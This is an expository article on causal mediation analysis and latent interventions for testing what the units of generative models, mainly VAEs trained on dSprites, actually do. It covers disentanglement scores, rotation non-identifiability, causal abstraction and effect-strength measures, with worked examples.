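# Causal mediation analysis and latent interventions: testing what the units of a generative model do

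## Generative models, their units, and the idea of an intervention

Latent interventions and causal mediation analysis are methods for finding out what a component inside a generative model does. A generative model produces data such as images, table rows or text. Researchers either set one of its components to a chosen value and observe the output, or change the input while holding the component fixed and measure how much of the input's effect on the output remains. The component being tested is called a unit, and can be a neuron, a larger block or a single number in a vector. The methods come from causal inference, the study of how to distinguish the causes of an outcome from things that merely occur with it. Researchers need them for neural networks because training adjusts a great many weights until the output is good, without anyone specifying what each unit should do. They have to find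 out afterwards how the units divide the work, if they divide it at all.

### An image in a variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, is a convenient model to start with because it compresses each input into a short list of numbers. An encoder network maps the input to a distribution over a few latent dimensions, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from a point drawn from that distribution. Most work on VAEs concerns images, but *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) also lists uses for tabular data, such as filling in missing entries, detecting anomalies and generating synthetic rows.

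*dSprites* (2017), by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, is a standard dataset of test images. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it comes in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. These five properties are the factors of the data, meaning that each can vary by itself. The dataset contains each of the 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 combinations exactly once, so a shape's size does not predict its position. It is better suited to controlled tests than photographs are, because a researcher can take any image and find another that differs from it in only one factor. However, a square looks much the same after a quarter turn, so changing the orientation label does not always visibly change the image.

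Suppose the input is a small heart near the left edge. In the VAE that Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) describe in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, four convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) and two ordinary layers of 256 neurons reduce the 4,096 pixels to 20 numbers. These are a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ for each of 10 latent dimensions. The model then draws a value for each dimension:

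z = μ + σε

Here ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With μ = 1.2, σ = 0.1 and ε = −0.5, the dimension's value is 1.15. The decoder, which has the encoder's layers in reverse order, turns the ten values into 4,096 probabilities, each the probability that a particular pixel is white.

Training adjusts both networks to make a loss small:

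loss = reconstruction error + KL term

The reconstruction error is high when the decoder gives low probability to the pixels of the original image. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the standard normal. Kingma and Welling derive it in closed form, and for a single latent dimension it comes to

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which gives the decoder a fairly exact value to work with, costs ½(4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 3.8 nats. So the encoder can pass on information about the image only at a price, and training settles on paying it where the gain in reconstruction is larger. The term also makes the decoder usable by itself. Because it pulls the latent values towards a standard normal, a researcher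 can draw a fresh vector from that distribution, decode it and expect something like a training image.

### The weight β and the dimensions that go unused

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a number β, so β = 1 gives the original VAE. At β = 4, the dimension with a KL of 3.8 nats adds 15.2 nats to the loss, and the model should keep using it only if it improves the reconstruction by at least that much. Higgins and colleagues wanted this pressure to give each factor its own latent dimension. On the set of 2D shapes, a model with β = 4 roughly did this. One dimension followed horizontal position, another vertical position and a third scale, while two shared rotation. In the model with β = 1, all dimensions but one mixed at least two factors. Higgins and colleagues also found that the factors become mixed again when β is too high.

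The pressure also makes reconstructions blurrier, and factors that change few pixels can vanish altogether. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that some models trained with β = 4 on images of a cube did not capture its rotation and drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place.

Burgess and colleagues measured the order in which a model begins to encode factors as its KL limit rises. They gave a simplified model the true dSprites factors instead of pixels, and raised the limit on its total KL from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. At 3.1 nats, the pictures it produced showed only the position of the shape. Scale had appeared by 7.3 nats, the identity of the shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels off gets most of its edge pixels wrong, which greatly increases the reconstruction error.

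A dimension that never reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset its KL penalty ends up with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input. This is called posterior collapse. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, explains it by the slope of the KL term, which pushes σ with a force of 1/σ − σ, upwards when σ is below 1 (at σ = 0.5 the force is 1.5) and downwards when σ is above 1. The reconstruction error pushes σ down, since noise in a useful dimension makes the reconstruction worse. Where a dimension contributes little, this push is weak and σ drifts towards 1. The added noise makes the dimension even less useful to the decoder, which weakens the push further. Demisse counted 16 collapsed dimensions in a VAE trained on black-and-white handwritten digits and 13 in one trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets. With less noise in the sampling step and the same KL penalty, the counts fell to 1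 and 0.

Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the model has lost. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, distinguish five kinds. They regard collapse as desirable when a model has more dimensions than the data require, as one would expect with ten dimensions and five factors. It is harmful when too much weight on the KL term shuts down dimensions needed for reconstruction, and they prove that training can also get stuck in a collapsed state when a much better solution exists. The number of unused dimensions varies between designs. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review of VAEs for sequences, reports 2, 8 and 12 collapsed dimensions out of 16 in three models of speech, and within each model the same dimensions stayed unused across recordings. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) uses a common counting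 rule from earlier work, which treats a dimension as active if the variance of its mean across the test data is above 0.01.

Unused dimensions are a useful control when testing units. In a model that Burgess and colleagues trained on coloured dSprites, the last two dimensions had practically zero KL, and changing their values had no effect on the image. These are separate facts. Zero KL means that the encoder puts no information into a dimension. Training made the decoder's output independent of these dimensions as well, because they supplied only noise and using that noise would have raised the reconstruction error.

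### Units in other generative models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. The generator's units are the coordinates of the random vector and the channels of its convolutional layers. Each channel is a map of one filter's responses across the image. A basic GAN has no encoder, so tests usually start from a random vector rather than a given photograph.

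Diffusion models start from pure noise and pass it many times through a network that has learned to remove a little noise at each step. A unit here is typically a channel or an attention head, which moves information between parts of the image. The same unit runs at every step, so researchers testing it have to state at which steps they intervene.

Language models predict the next token (a word or part of one), append it to the text and repeat. Most are stacks of layers that contain neurons and attention heads, and researchers often test one head or neuron at one position in the text. The choice of unit is less obvious than in a VAE. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) sort research on language models by the kind of unit each study uses, and they complain that many studies never explicitly define theirs.

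### Observing a unit and setting it

Running a model on many inputs and noting when a unit's value is high can mislead us about what the unit does if attributes occur together. Suppose 40 of the people in 100 portraits have grey hair, and 30 of those 40 wear glasses, compared with 12 of the other 60. Suppose also that a VAE reconstructs all the portraits faithfully and has one unit that produces grey hair and another that produces glasses. Glasses then appear in 75 per cent of the portraits where the hair unit is high and 20 per cent of those where it is low, so an observer would have good statistical grounds for calling it a glasses unit. But if we force the hair unit high for all 100 portraits and change nothing else, everyone has grey hair and 42 people still wear glasses, the same number as when we force it low.

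Intervention can also confirm that a unit affects several attributes. When Higgins and colleagues varied a single dimension of a β = 1 model trained on photographs of celebrities, the head angle, facial expression, presence of glasses and apparent gender all changed, which showed that the model itself had linked these attributes.

Causal inference uses a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish intervening on a variable from observing it. The expression do(z = v) means setting the variable z to the value v, regardless of its usual causes. Conditioning on z = v means selecting the cases in which z happened to equal v, along with everything that tends to accompany that value. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, give the example of a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Knowing an object's colour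 then helps to guess its shape, but repainting the object does not change its shape. In symbols, p(shape | do(colour = red)) = p(shape), while p(shape | colour = red) generally differs from p(shape).

Suter and colleagues also prove that without such a common cause behind the factors, selecting images by a factor gives the same distribution of images as setting the factor. dSprites meets that condition by construction. But the result concerns only factors and images. The encoder computes a latent dimension's value from the image, so the dimension's correlation with horizontal position describes what the encoder does. Even with dSprites, a researcher has to change that value and decode to learn whether the decoder uses the dimension to place the shape.

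In a VAE, the operation do(z = v) takes one line of code. We encode the heart, overwrite one of the ten latent values with v, leave the other nine unchanged, and decode. The assignment z = v replaces z = μ + σε for that dimension.

Trained networks are easier to study causally than most things. A doctor cannot observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug, so trials compare groups and estimate an average effect. Researchers with access to a network's weights can read and set every variable and run the same input as often as they like. They can therefore measure the effect of an intervention on a single image by running the network with and without it and subtracting one result from the other. Random noise can also make the two runs differ. If a dimension has σ = 0.1 and each run draws its noise separately, its two values will typically differ by about 0.14 (√2 × 0.1,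 the standard deviation of the difference) even when the input has not changed. Using the same noise ε in both runs, or setting ε to zero in both, removes this difference.

Many tests compare a clean run, in which the model processes the original input, with a perturbed run, in which it processes the same input with one factor changed. For example, the clean run might use the heart near the left edge, and the perturbed run the same heart further to the right. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) adapted these methods to VAEs in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*. They subtract the encoder's output in one run from its output in the other to see which latent dimensions respond to the factor. A response shows that the change in the input affected a dimension, but not whether the change in that dimension affected the model's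 output.

The tests measure two things about a unit. The first is how the output changes when a researcher sets the unit's value. For a latent dimension, the causal effect strength is the average size of that change. The second is how much of the effect of an input change passes through the unit. The mediation ratio is the share of the total effect that disappears when the unit keeps its clean-run value during the perturbed run. The two measures can differ widely for the same unit. In a VAE that keeps scale and position in separate dimensions, setting the scale dimension changes the heart's size, so its effect on the image is large. But when the heart in the input moves to the right, keeping the scale dimension at its clean-run value removes almost none of the effect, because the movement reaches the output through another dimension.

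## What it means for a unit to carry a factor

Researchers who say that a unit carries a factor, or that it encodes or represents one, may mean any of four things:

- Prediction: knowing the unit's value helps in guessing the factor.
- Response: the unit's value changes when a researcher changes the factor in the input and leaves everything else alone.
- Control: the factor changes in the output when a researcher sets the unit to another value.
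- Exclusivity: the unit responds to this factor, or controls it, and does so for no other factor.

Each claim needs its own test, because a unit can satisfy one of them without satisfying the next.

A unit can predict a factor without responding to it when that factor tends to occur with another in the data, as shape and colour do in the 3D printer example. Suppose the printer has made 50 cubes, 45 of them red, and 50 balls, 5 of them red. A unit that is high only for red objects then lets us guess the shape correctly 90 times out of 100, but it stays high if we replace a red cube with a red ball. Researchers often test for prediction with a probe, a small model trained to predict a factor from a network's activations (the values of its units on a given input). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, lists several weaknesses of probes, including that they detect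 correlations rather than causal variables.

A unit can also respond to a factor without affecting it in the output. Suppose two neurons in one layer, a and b, both equal the heart's size s, and the next layer computes the width of the drawn heart as 20a + 0b. When s rises from 0.5 to 1, both neurons rise by 0.5 and the width goes from 10 to 20 pixels. A probe on b would predict size perfectly, but changing b would not change the drawing. A VAE's loss does not remove such a neuron, because the KL term applies only to the latent dimensions.

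The dimension that Higgins and colleagues varied in their model of celebrity photographs shows control without exclusivity, since varying it changed several attributes at once. Exclusivity needs checking in both the encoder and the decoder. A latent dimension might respond only to size in the encoder, while the decoder uses it to draw both size and brightness. A unit that is exclusive to a factor also need not contain all the information about it. Suter and colleagues point out that a model may describe an angle by its cosine and its sine in two separate dimensions. Each responds only to the angle, but the cosine is 0.5 at both 60 and 300 degrees, so one dimension by itself does not determine the angle.

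A unit can also control a factor without responding to it. A basic GAN receives no photograph for its units to respond to, but setting one coordinate of its random input vector may still change the size of the object in the generated image.

### Measuring how far a latent dimension stays put

Suter and colleagues developed a score for response and exclusivity. They intervene on the factors and observe the encoder, and they never run the decoder. Their interventional effect of a factor G on a latent dimension z is

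p(z | do(G = g)) = ∫ q(z | x) p(x | do(G = g)) dx

Here x is an image and q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for that image. In practice, we set the factor to g, collect the resulting images, encode them and look at how the values of z are distributed.

To find out whether a dimension is exclusive to scale, we take all images of one size and compute the dimension's average value over them. (In dSprites there are 122,880 images of each size.) We then look for the image in this group whose value lies furthest from the average. Since size is constant within the group, the distance shows how far the other factors can move the dimension at worst. We repeat this for every size and average the worst distances. Finally, we divide by the worst distance from the overall average when no factor is fixed, which gives

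interventional robustness score = 1 − (average worst shift with the factor fixed) / (worst shift with nothing fixed)

The score is 1 if the other factors cannot change the dimension's value, and 0 if fixing the factor makes no difference. Suter and colleagues calculate it for every factor and take the highest result as the dimension's score. They also define it for groups of factors, so the designer of a grasping robot could check whether the features that describe an object's shape and weight stay the same when its colour changes.

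Because the score uses the worst case, it can be low even when one factor dominates. Suppose a dimension's value is s + 0.3(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄), where scale s is −1, 0 or 1 and each of the other four factors p is −1 or 1. Scale accounts for 65 per cent of the variance and each of the others for about 9 per cent, so comparing the factors one at a time makes this look like a scale dimension. But the other four can move the value up to 1.2 from its average when scale is fixed, and the value can be up to 2.2 from its average when nothing is fixed. The score is therefore 1 − 1.2/2.2, or 0.45. With only one other factor, it would be 1 − 0.3/1.3, or 0.77.

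When factors are correlated, as with the printed cubes and balls, a plain average over images mixes their effects. Suter and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to images whose combinations of factor values are common. The correction works only if the factors do not cause one another and the researcher has labels for them. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of images, but the number of combinations the data must cover grows exponentially with the number of factors.

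They applied the score to five kinds of VAE, each with ten latent dimensions: the standard VAE, an annealed β-VAE, whose penalty changes during training, and three variants (DIP-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE) that penalise statistical dependence between the dimensions. For comparison, they computed two scores based on prediction. The feature-importance score, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict each factor from the ten dimensions, and is high when each dimension helps to predict only one factor. The accuracy of the forest's predictions is called informativeness. The mutual-information score, from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), measures how much information each dimension's value gives about each factor.

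| Model | Interventional robustness | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The β-TCVAE ranks first on robustness and last on feature importance. Suter and colleagues attribute the low feature-importance score partly to the settings they took from the original publication, whose authors had not counted shape as a factor, and partly to the model having few active dimensions. The three scores also average the dimensions differently, so inactive dimensions can affect each score differently.

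Individual dimensions give clearer evidence than these averages. Across all 50 dimensions, robustness and mutual-information scores tended to rise together, but some dimensions scored high on mutual information and low on robustness. One of these, Z₆ in the DIP-VAE, ranked in the top 18 per cent on feature importance, the top 33 per cent on mutual information and the bottom 4 per cent on robustness. Its average value was almost a linear function of scale, but changing a shape's horizontal position, vertical position or orientation could change that value considerably while scale stayed the same. Z₆ would therefore measure size well on average but give large errors for shapes in particular places. Z₃ in the same model followed vertical position and scored well on all three measures.

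### The rotation problem

Exclusivity is also difficult to obtain through training, because a model in which every dimension carries one factor can produce the same data as a model in which none does. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) note in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that if an autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, we can apply any invertible transformation to the encoder's output and undo it at the start of the decoder without changing the reconstructions. A VAE's prior rules out some of these transformations, such as doubling every latent value, because the result would no longer have a standard normal distribution, but it does not rule out rotations.

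Take two latent dimensions z₁ and z₂ with independent standard normal distributions, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂². So u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. We can build a second decoder that takes u₁ and u₂, recovers z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and then does what the first decoder did. Given random draws from the prior, both decoders generate images with exactly the same probabilities.

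The units of the two models behave differently when we set them. Suppose that in the first model, raising z₁ by 1 moves the heart 10 pixels to the right and raising z₂ by 1 makes it 4 pixels wider, so each dimension controls one factor. In the second model, raising u₁ by 1 raises z₁ and z₂ by 1/√2 each, or about 0.71, so the heart moves 7.1 pixels to the right and becomes 2.8 pixels wider. If the encoder follows the two factors exactly and both have the same range, the robustness score of each dimension drops from 1 in the first model to 0.5 in the second.

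Locatello and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of argument into a general result about disentanglement, the goal of giving each factor its own latent dimension. Ahuja and colleagues cite this result and earlier work by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) as showing that no method is guaranteed to recover the true factors of an arbitrary process from its data alone. This limits what training without labels can guarantee, but the units of a finished model are no harder to test, because u₁ has a definite effect on the image whether or not the model could have used other axes.

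Experiments show some sign of this freedom. When Roy and colleagues trained the same β-VAE on dSprites from three random starting points, its feature-importance score ranged from 0.157 to 0.471. Scores for the five methods that Suter and colleagues compared varied less, from 0.16 to 0.39. Suter and colleagues used only one model per method, so their ranking may reflect the starting points as much as the methods.

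### What can fix the axes

One reply is that a VAE's encoder is not indifferent to rotation. It gives each dimension its own σ and cannot express a correlation between two dimensions, so its posterior (the distribution it assigns to the latent values for one image) is diagonal, meaning that its axes always line up with the dimensions. We can calculate what this costs the rotated model. Suppose an image determines z₁ to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and z₂ to within 0.5, and the two errors are normal and independent. The first encoder can output these two numbers. After the rotation, the errors in u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.92, which the encoder has no means of expressing. The best it can do is to use σ = 0.14 for both. The precisions 1/σ² of the original dimensions are 100 and 4, and the loss rises by

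½ ln(((100 + 4)/2)² / (100 × 4)) = ½ ln 6.76 ≈ 0.96 nats

per image. So training does favour the original axes here. But the advantage depends on the difference between the two precisions. If both errors were 0.1, the fraction would be 1, its logarithm would be 0 and the rotation would cost nothing. We would expect this to be nearly the case for horizontal and vertical position, because a mistake of one pixel in either direction changes about as many pixels of the image.

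The shape of the data can help identify the axes where the posterior does not. Positions in dSprites fill a square, and any horizontal position can occur with any vertical one. If we describe them along the diagonals instead, the square becomes a diamond, and a shape at the far end of one diagonal must be in the middle of the other. Ahuja and colleagues prove that when the possible values of the latent factors do not restrict each other in this way, an encoder whose outputs are also required not to restrict each other can recover the factors from ordinary data. The proof assumes that a polynomial function generates the data and maps different sets of factors to different images. A standard normal distribution has no corners, so this method cannot find the axes for the pair z₁ and z₂ above.

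Data from interventions gives a stronger guarantee. Ahuja and colleagues describe images of two balls in which the first ball's position influences the second's. Suppose we have ordinary images and another set in which an intervention fixes the second ball's height while everything else varies. The encoder and a polynomial decoder must together reconstruct all the images, and one of the encoder's outputs must stay constant across the images from the intervention.

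The proof has two steps. The polynomials first reduce the possible transformations to linear ones, apart from a constant shift. To see why, take a single factor z and let both the true process and the learned decoder be polynomials of degree two. If the learned latent ẑ were quadratic in z, then ẑ² would contain z⁴, and no term in the true process could match it. So each learned latent must be a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant:

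ẑ = e·(height of the second ball) + a·(all other factors) + b

The intervention fixes the height and lets the other factors vary freely, so ẑ can stay constant across the resulting images, as required, only if a = 0. The learned latent therefore equals the height up to a shift b and a scale e. The same argument rules out the rotated axis, since u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 cannot stay constant when z₁ is fixed and z₂ varies.

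The researcher does not need to know which factor was fixed, or at what value. The researcher can even select images in which a factor happens to have the same value, such as the same background colour, as long as the other factors still vary in every direction. If the process is not polynomial, the guarantee is only approximate and requires many sets of images for each factor, each with a different fixed value. The shift and scale remain unknown in every case, so setting a latent dimension to 1 does not have a consistent meaning across models. Researchers who compare such settings have to say what change in the factor each one corresponds to.

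### Checking a score against its own formula

Several scores summarise exclusivity in one number, and it is worth putting simple cases into a formula before relying on its results. Roy (2025), in *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, the May 2025 version of the framework by Roy and colleagues, scores how polysemantic a unit is. A monosemantic unit responds to one factor and a polysemantic unit to several. Roy first measures the unit's response R to each factor, as the average absolute change in its activation when that factor changes in the input, and then calculates

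polysemanticity = (sum of the squared responses) / (sum of the responses)² × number of factors

According to the paper, the score runs from 1 for a perfectly monosemantic unit to the number of factors for a unit that responds equally to all of them, but the formula gives the reverse. With five factors, a unit that responds only to the first scores 1/1 × 5 = 5, and a unit that responds equally to all five scores 5/25 × 5 = 1. Inverting the fraction and omitting the multiplication gives the range Roy describes.

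| Responses to five factors | Roy's formula | (Sum of responses)² / sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.78 | 1.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 |

The reported results fit neither version. Both formulas have a minimum of 1, because the square of a sum of n numbers is never larger than n times the sum of their squares, yet Roy gives average scores for the latent dimensions of 0.837 in a standard VAE, 0.612 in a β-VAE and 0.493 in a FactorVAE. Perhaps the code left out the multiplication by the number of factors. For five factors, the original fraction alone runs from 0.2 to 1, a range that includes all three averages. In that case a high score would mean a monosemantic unit, and the FactorVAE, which Roy ranks as the most specialised of the three, would be the least specialised. The paper does not contain enough information to determine whether the code omitted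 this step.

Its results for the first two encoder layers are also hard to interpret. Every unit there scores exactly 1.000 in all three models. Roy calls these units exclusively polysemantic, although the paper defines 1 as the monosemantic end of the scale. The formula does give 1 for equal responses, but it would be strange for training to produce equal responses in every unit of all three models. A default value in the code could also produce these scores.

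In the later version, Roy and colleagues report scores of about 1.000 for all architectures and datasets, and conclude that 100 per cent of the units are monosemantic, compared with 27 to 59 per cent in the earlier version. They attribute the change to measuring causal effect strength instead of changes in a unit's activation. The two measures could well give different results, because a change in activation is evidence of response, while causal effect strength is evidence of control.

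But causal effect strength measures how much the pixels change, and its definition doesn't refer to any factor. If a dimension has the same effect strength for all five factors, the formula from the earlier version gives exactly 1, whatever the dimension does to the image. The later study also contains evidence that not every dimension is monosemantic. A β-VAE with β = 1 had a feature-importance score of only 0.094 on dSprites, where 1 would mean that each dimension helps to predict a single factor. The 100 per cent is therefore more likely to come from the way the score works than from the models. To test whether a dimension controls only one factor, researchers would need to measure the factors in the decoded images, such as the shape's width and position, and record how much each changes.

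### The choice of factors

All of these tests start from a list of labelled factors that researchers choose before they intervene. Suppose one VAE stores a shape's horizontal position in z₁ and its vertical position in z₂, while its rotated twin stores the shape's position along the two diagonals. With the usual dSprites labels, which give horizontal and vertical position, only the first model has exclusive units. If the labels gave position along each diagonal instead, only the second would. Suter and colleagues require that each factor can be changed without affecting the others. This excludes some lists, such as one with both the width and the area of a square, but both descriptions of position meet the requirement except near the edges of the image.

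Photographs often have no agreed list of factors. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit carries age has to decide what counts as changing a person's age in a picture. Adding wrinkles, turning the hair grey and replacing the person with an older relative are three different interventions, and a unit might respond to only one of them. The mathematics of causal inference applies once the researcher has chosen an intervention, but it doesn't determine which one to choose. According to this objection, a finding that a unit carries a factor partly reflects how the researcher defined that factor.

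In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer. They treat the researcher's description as a small causal model, with variables such as position and size, and test whether it faithfully simplifies the network. The researcher still chooses the variables and proposes which parts of the network correspond to each one. The small model then predicts what will happen when someone replaces those parts' values with their values from another run. If the network does something else, the description is wrong about that case.

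For example, suppose one run generates a small heart on the left, with original latent values (z₁, z₂) = (−1, −1) for horizontal position and size, and a second run generates a large heart on the right, with values (1, 1). If a part of the network holds only the position, copying its value from the second run into the first should produce a small heart on the right. In the rotated model, u₁ is −√2 in the first run and √2 in the second, while u₂ is 0 in both. Copying u₁ alone turns the small heart on the left into a large heart on the right, so u₁ does not hold only the position. But if we copy the combination (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and leave (u₁ + u₂)/√2 unchanged, we get a small heart on the right.

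Geiger and colleagues allow such changes of variables in general, so a factor can have a definite place in a network without having its own unit. Rotations are enough to find the features if the network stores them along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues mention "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as a case where only a non-linear change of variables would find the features, and they leave open what the right units of analysis are. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A researcher decides which interventions to include, how to compare the network's output with the prediction and how to combine the results, for example as the percentage of patches with the predicted outcome.

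More than one description can pass the test. In either of the twin models, horizontal and vertical position can pass, and so can the two diagonals, because each pair is an exact change of variables from the other. Researchers have to choose between them on other grounds. For example, someone who wants to line up objects along the bottom of a picture has good reason to use horizontal and vertical position, whichever axes the network uses.

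## Setting a latent dimension and measuring the output

To test control in a VAE, a researcher applies do(z = v) to an encoded image, decodes the result and compares it with the decoding of the unchanged vector. The test is repeated for other values, images and dimensions. With ten dimensions, 100 images and the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3, it takes 7,000 decodings, plus 100 of the unchanged vectors.

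Those 100 extra decodings are necessary because a VAE does not reconstruct images perfectly. If the researcher compared the altered output with the original image instead, the reconstruction error would count as an effect of the intervention, and even an unused dimension would seem to affect the output.

Researchers often increase one latent dimension through its range and print the outputs side by side, which they call a latent traversal. A traversal can reveal a change nobody had thought to measure, as it did when Higgins and colleagues applied it to celebrity faces. But judging hundreds of dimensions by eye is slow, and two people may disagree about whether a face has also become slightly older. Roy and colleagues therefore sweep each dimension from −3 to 3 and summarise the outcome in two numbers.

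### Effect strength and specificity

The causal effect strength (CES) of dimension i is

CES(i) = average of ‖D(z with zᵢ = v) − D(z)‖²

Here D(z) is the decoder's output for the latent vector z. The double bars and the square mean that we square the change in each pixel and add the results. We average over the images and the values v.

The second number, which Roy and colleagues call intervention specificity, describes how concentrated the change is. We express each pixel's squared change as a share p of the total, calculate the entropy H = −Σ p ln p of these shares, and take

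specificity = 1 / (H + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If n pixels change by the same amount, each has a share of 1/n and the entropy is ln n. Specificity therefore depends on how many pixels change, and is higher when there are fewer of them.

Suppose a white sprite of 200 pixels moves clear of its old place in a 64 by 64 image. The 200 pixels it leaves turn black and the 200 it now covers turn white, so 400 pixels change by 1. The squared change is 400 and the specificity is 1/ln 400, or about 0.17. Now suppose the sprite stays where it is and the other 3,896 pixels brighten by 0.4. The squared change is 3,896 × 0.16, or about 623, and the specificity is 0.12. We can work out other cases in the same way:

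| Change in the image | Squared change | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 200-pixel sprite moves clear of its old place | 400 | 0.17 |
| Background brightens by 0.4 | 623 | 0.12 |
| 200-pixel sprite grows to 300 pixels | 100 | 0.22 |
| 50-pixel sprite moves clear of its old place | 100 | 0.22 |

The background change has the highest CES in the table. Roy and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that CES combines the size of a change with the area it covers, and they offer specificity as a first step towards separating the two. But growth and movement, in the last two rows, have the same values on both measures, so we cannot tell from CES and specificity which factor changed. We also cannot tell how far the sprite has moved once it no longer overlaps its old position, since shifts of 20 and 30 pixels change the same number of pixels.

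Specificity does not show whether a dimension controls only one factor, because a dimension that moves a heart and also turns it into a square of the same area changes about as many pixels as one that only moves it. Most effects also have specificity values in a narrow range. The lowest possible value for a 64 by 64 image is 0.12, which occurs when every pixel changes equally. The study found values of about 0.19 for the VAEs with continuous latent dimensions on dSprites, equivalent to about 190 pixels changing equally.

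CES also depends on where the encoder places the images. If the output changed linearly with the latent value, an image with starting value z would contribute in proportion to the average of (v − z)², which is 3 + z² when v is spread evenly from −3 to 3. An image that starts at 2 would then count 7/3 times as much as one that starts at 0, even though the decoder responds to the dimension the same way for both.

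### A table of latent dimensions and factors

The factors in a decoded dSprites image are fairly easy to measure. The average coordinates of the white pixels give the position of the shape, and a small network trained on labelled images could estimate its size and orientation. To find out which factor a dimension controls, a researcher measures every factor before and after the intervention and averages the absolute changes. Dividing each average by the factor's standard deviation in the dataset puts positions and sizes on a common scale. The results for two dimensions might look like this:

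| Latent dimension set | Change in horizontal position | Change in scale |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both dimensions are fairly specific in the ordinary sense. Position accounts for 92 per cent of the change in the first row, and scale for 75 per cent in the second. But z₁ has a much stronger effect. It moves the shape by about 11 of the 32 position steps in dSprites, while z₂ changes the size by about half of one size step. A ranking by CES would put z₂ near the bottom, although it is the one to use for adjusting an object's size without moving it.

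Measurement errors can make such a table misleading. If the researcher estimates size from the number of white pixels, a dimension that turns squares into thin ellipses will seem to control size. A measuring network can also make mistakes on decoded images that look unlike its training images.

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, use the VAE's own encoder to measure the output. They replace the value of dimension j, decode, encode the result and record how much the encoder's value for each dimension k has changed:

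Mⱼₖ² = ½ × average of (change in dimension k)²

The replacement value is a fresh random draw. When the old and new values both come from a standard normal distribution and the encoder recovers them exactly, their average squared difference is 2, so Mⱼⱼ equals 1. For a collapsed dimension, Mⱼⱼ is close to 0.

Researchers can use labels to relate the dimensions to factors. Leeb and colleagues take images that differ in only one factor and set dimension j only to values it takes in those images. If the dimension stores only size, its values hardly vary among images that differ only in colour, so the intervention has almost no effect. They repeat this for every factor and dimension to fill the table.

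Their main example is a VAE with β = 4 and 24 latent dimensions, trained on 3DShapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a coloured room. They compare the table with the shares of feature importance that the Eastwood and Williams method assigns to the same dimensions. The two mostly agree, but differ for scale and shape:

| Factor and measure | Dimension 4 | Dimension 20 | Dimension 21 |
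|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, feature importance | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Scale, response to intervention | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Shape, feature importance | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Shape, response to intervention | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The prediction method scores dimension 4 as partly responsible for scale, but the interventions show that it has almost no effect on scale. Leeb and colleagues attribute the prediction method's result to a misleading correlation. When they set dimension 20, the encoder's value for dimension 4 changed by 0.17, but setting dimension 4 changed the value for dimension 20 by only 0.03. They conclude that dimension 20 is a cause of dimension 4 in the learned model.

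The decoder, however, receives the two dimensions as separate inputs, so neither can act on the other there. The link between them must come from the encoder, which represents a change in the decoded object's size partly as a change in shape. The table suggests another reason dimension 4 gets credit for scale. Dimension 20 responds slightly to shape as well as to scale, so predicting scale from it would be more accurate with a correction for shape, and dimension 4 provides the information needed for that correction. Dimension 4 could therefore help predict scale even if its own value were independent of scale.

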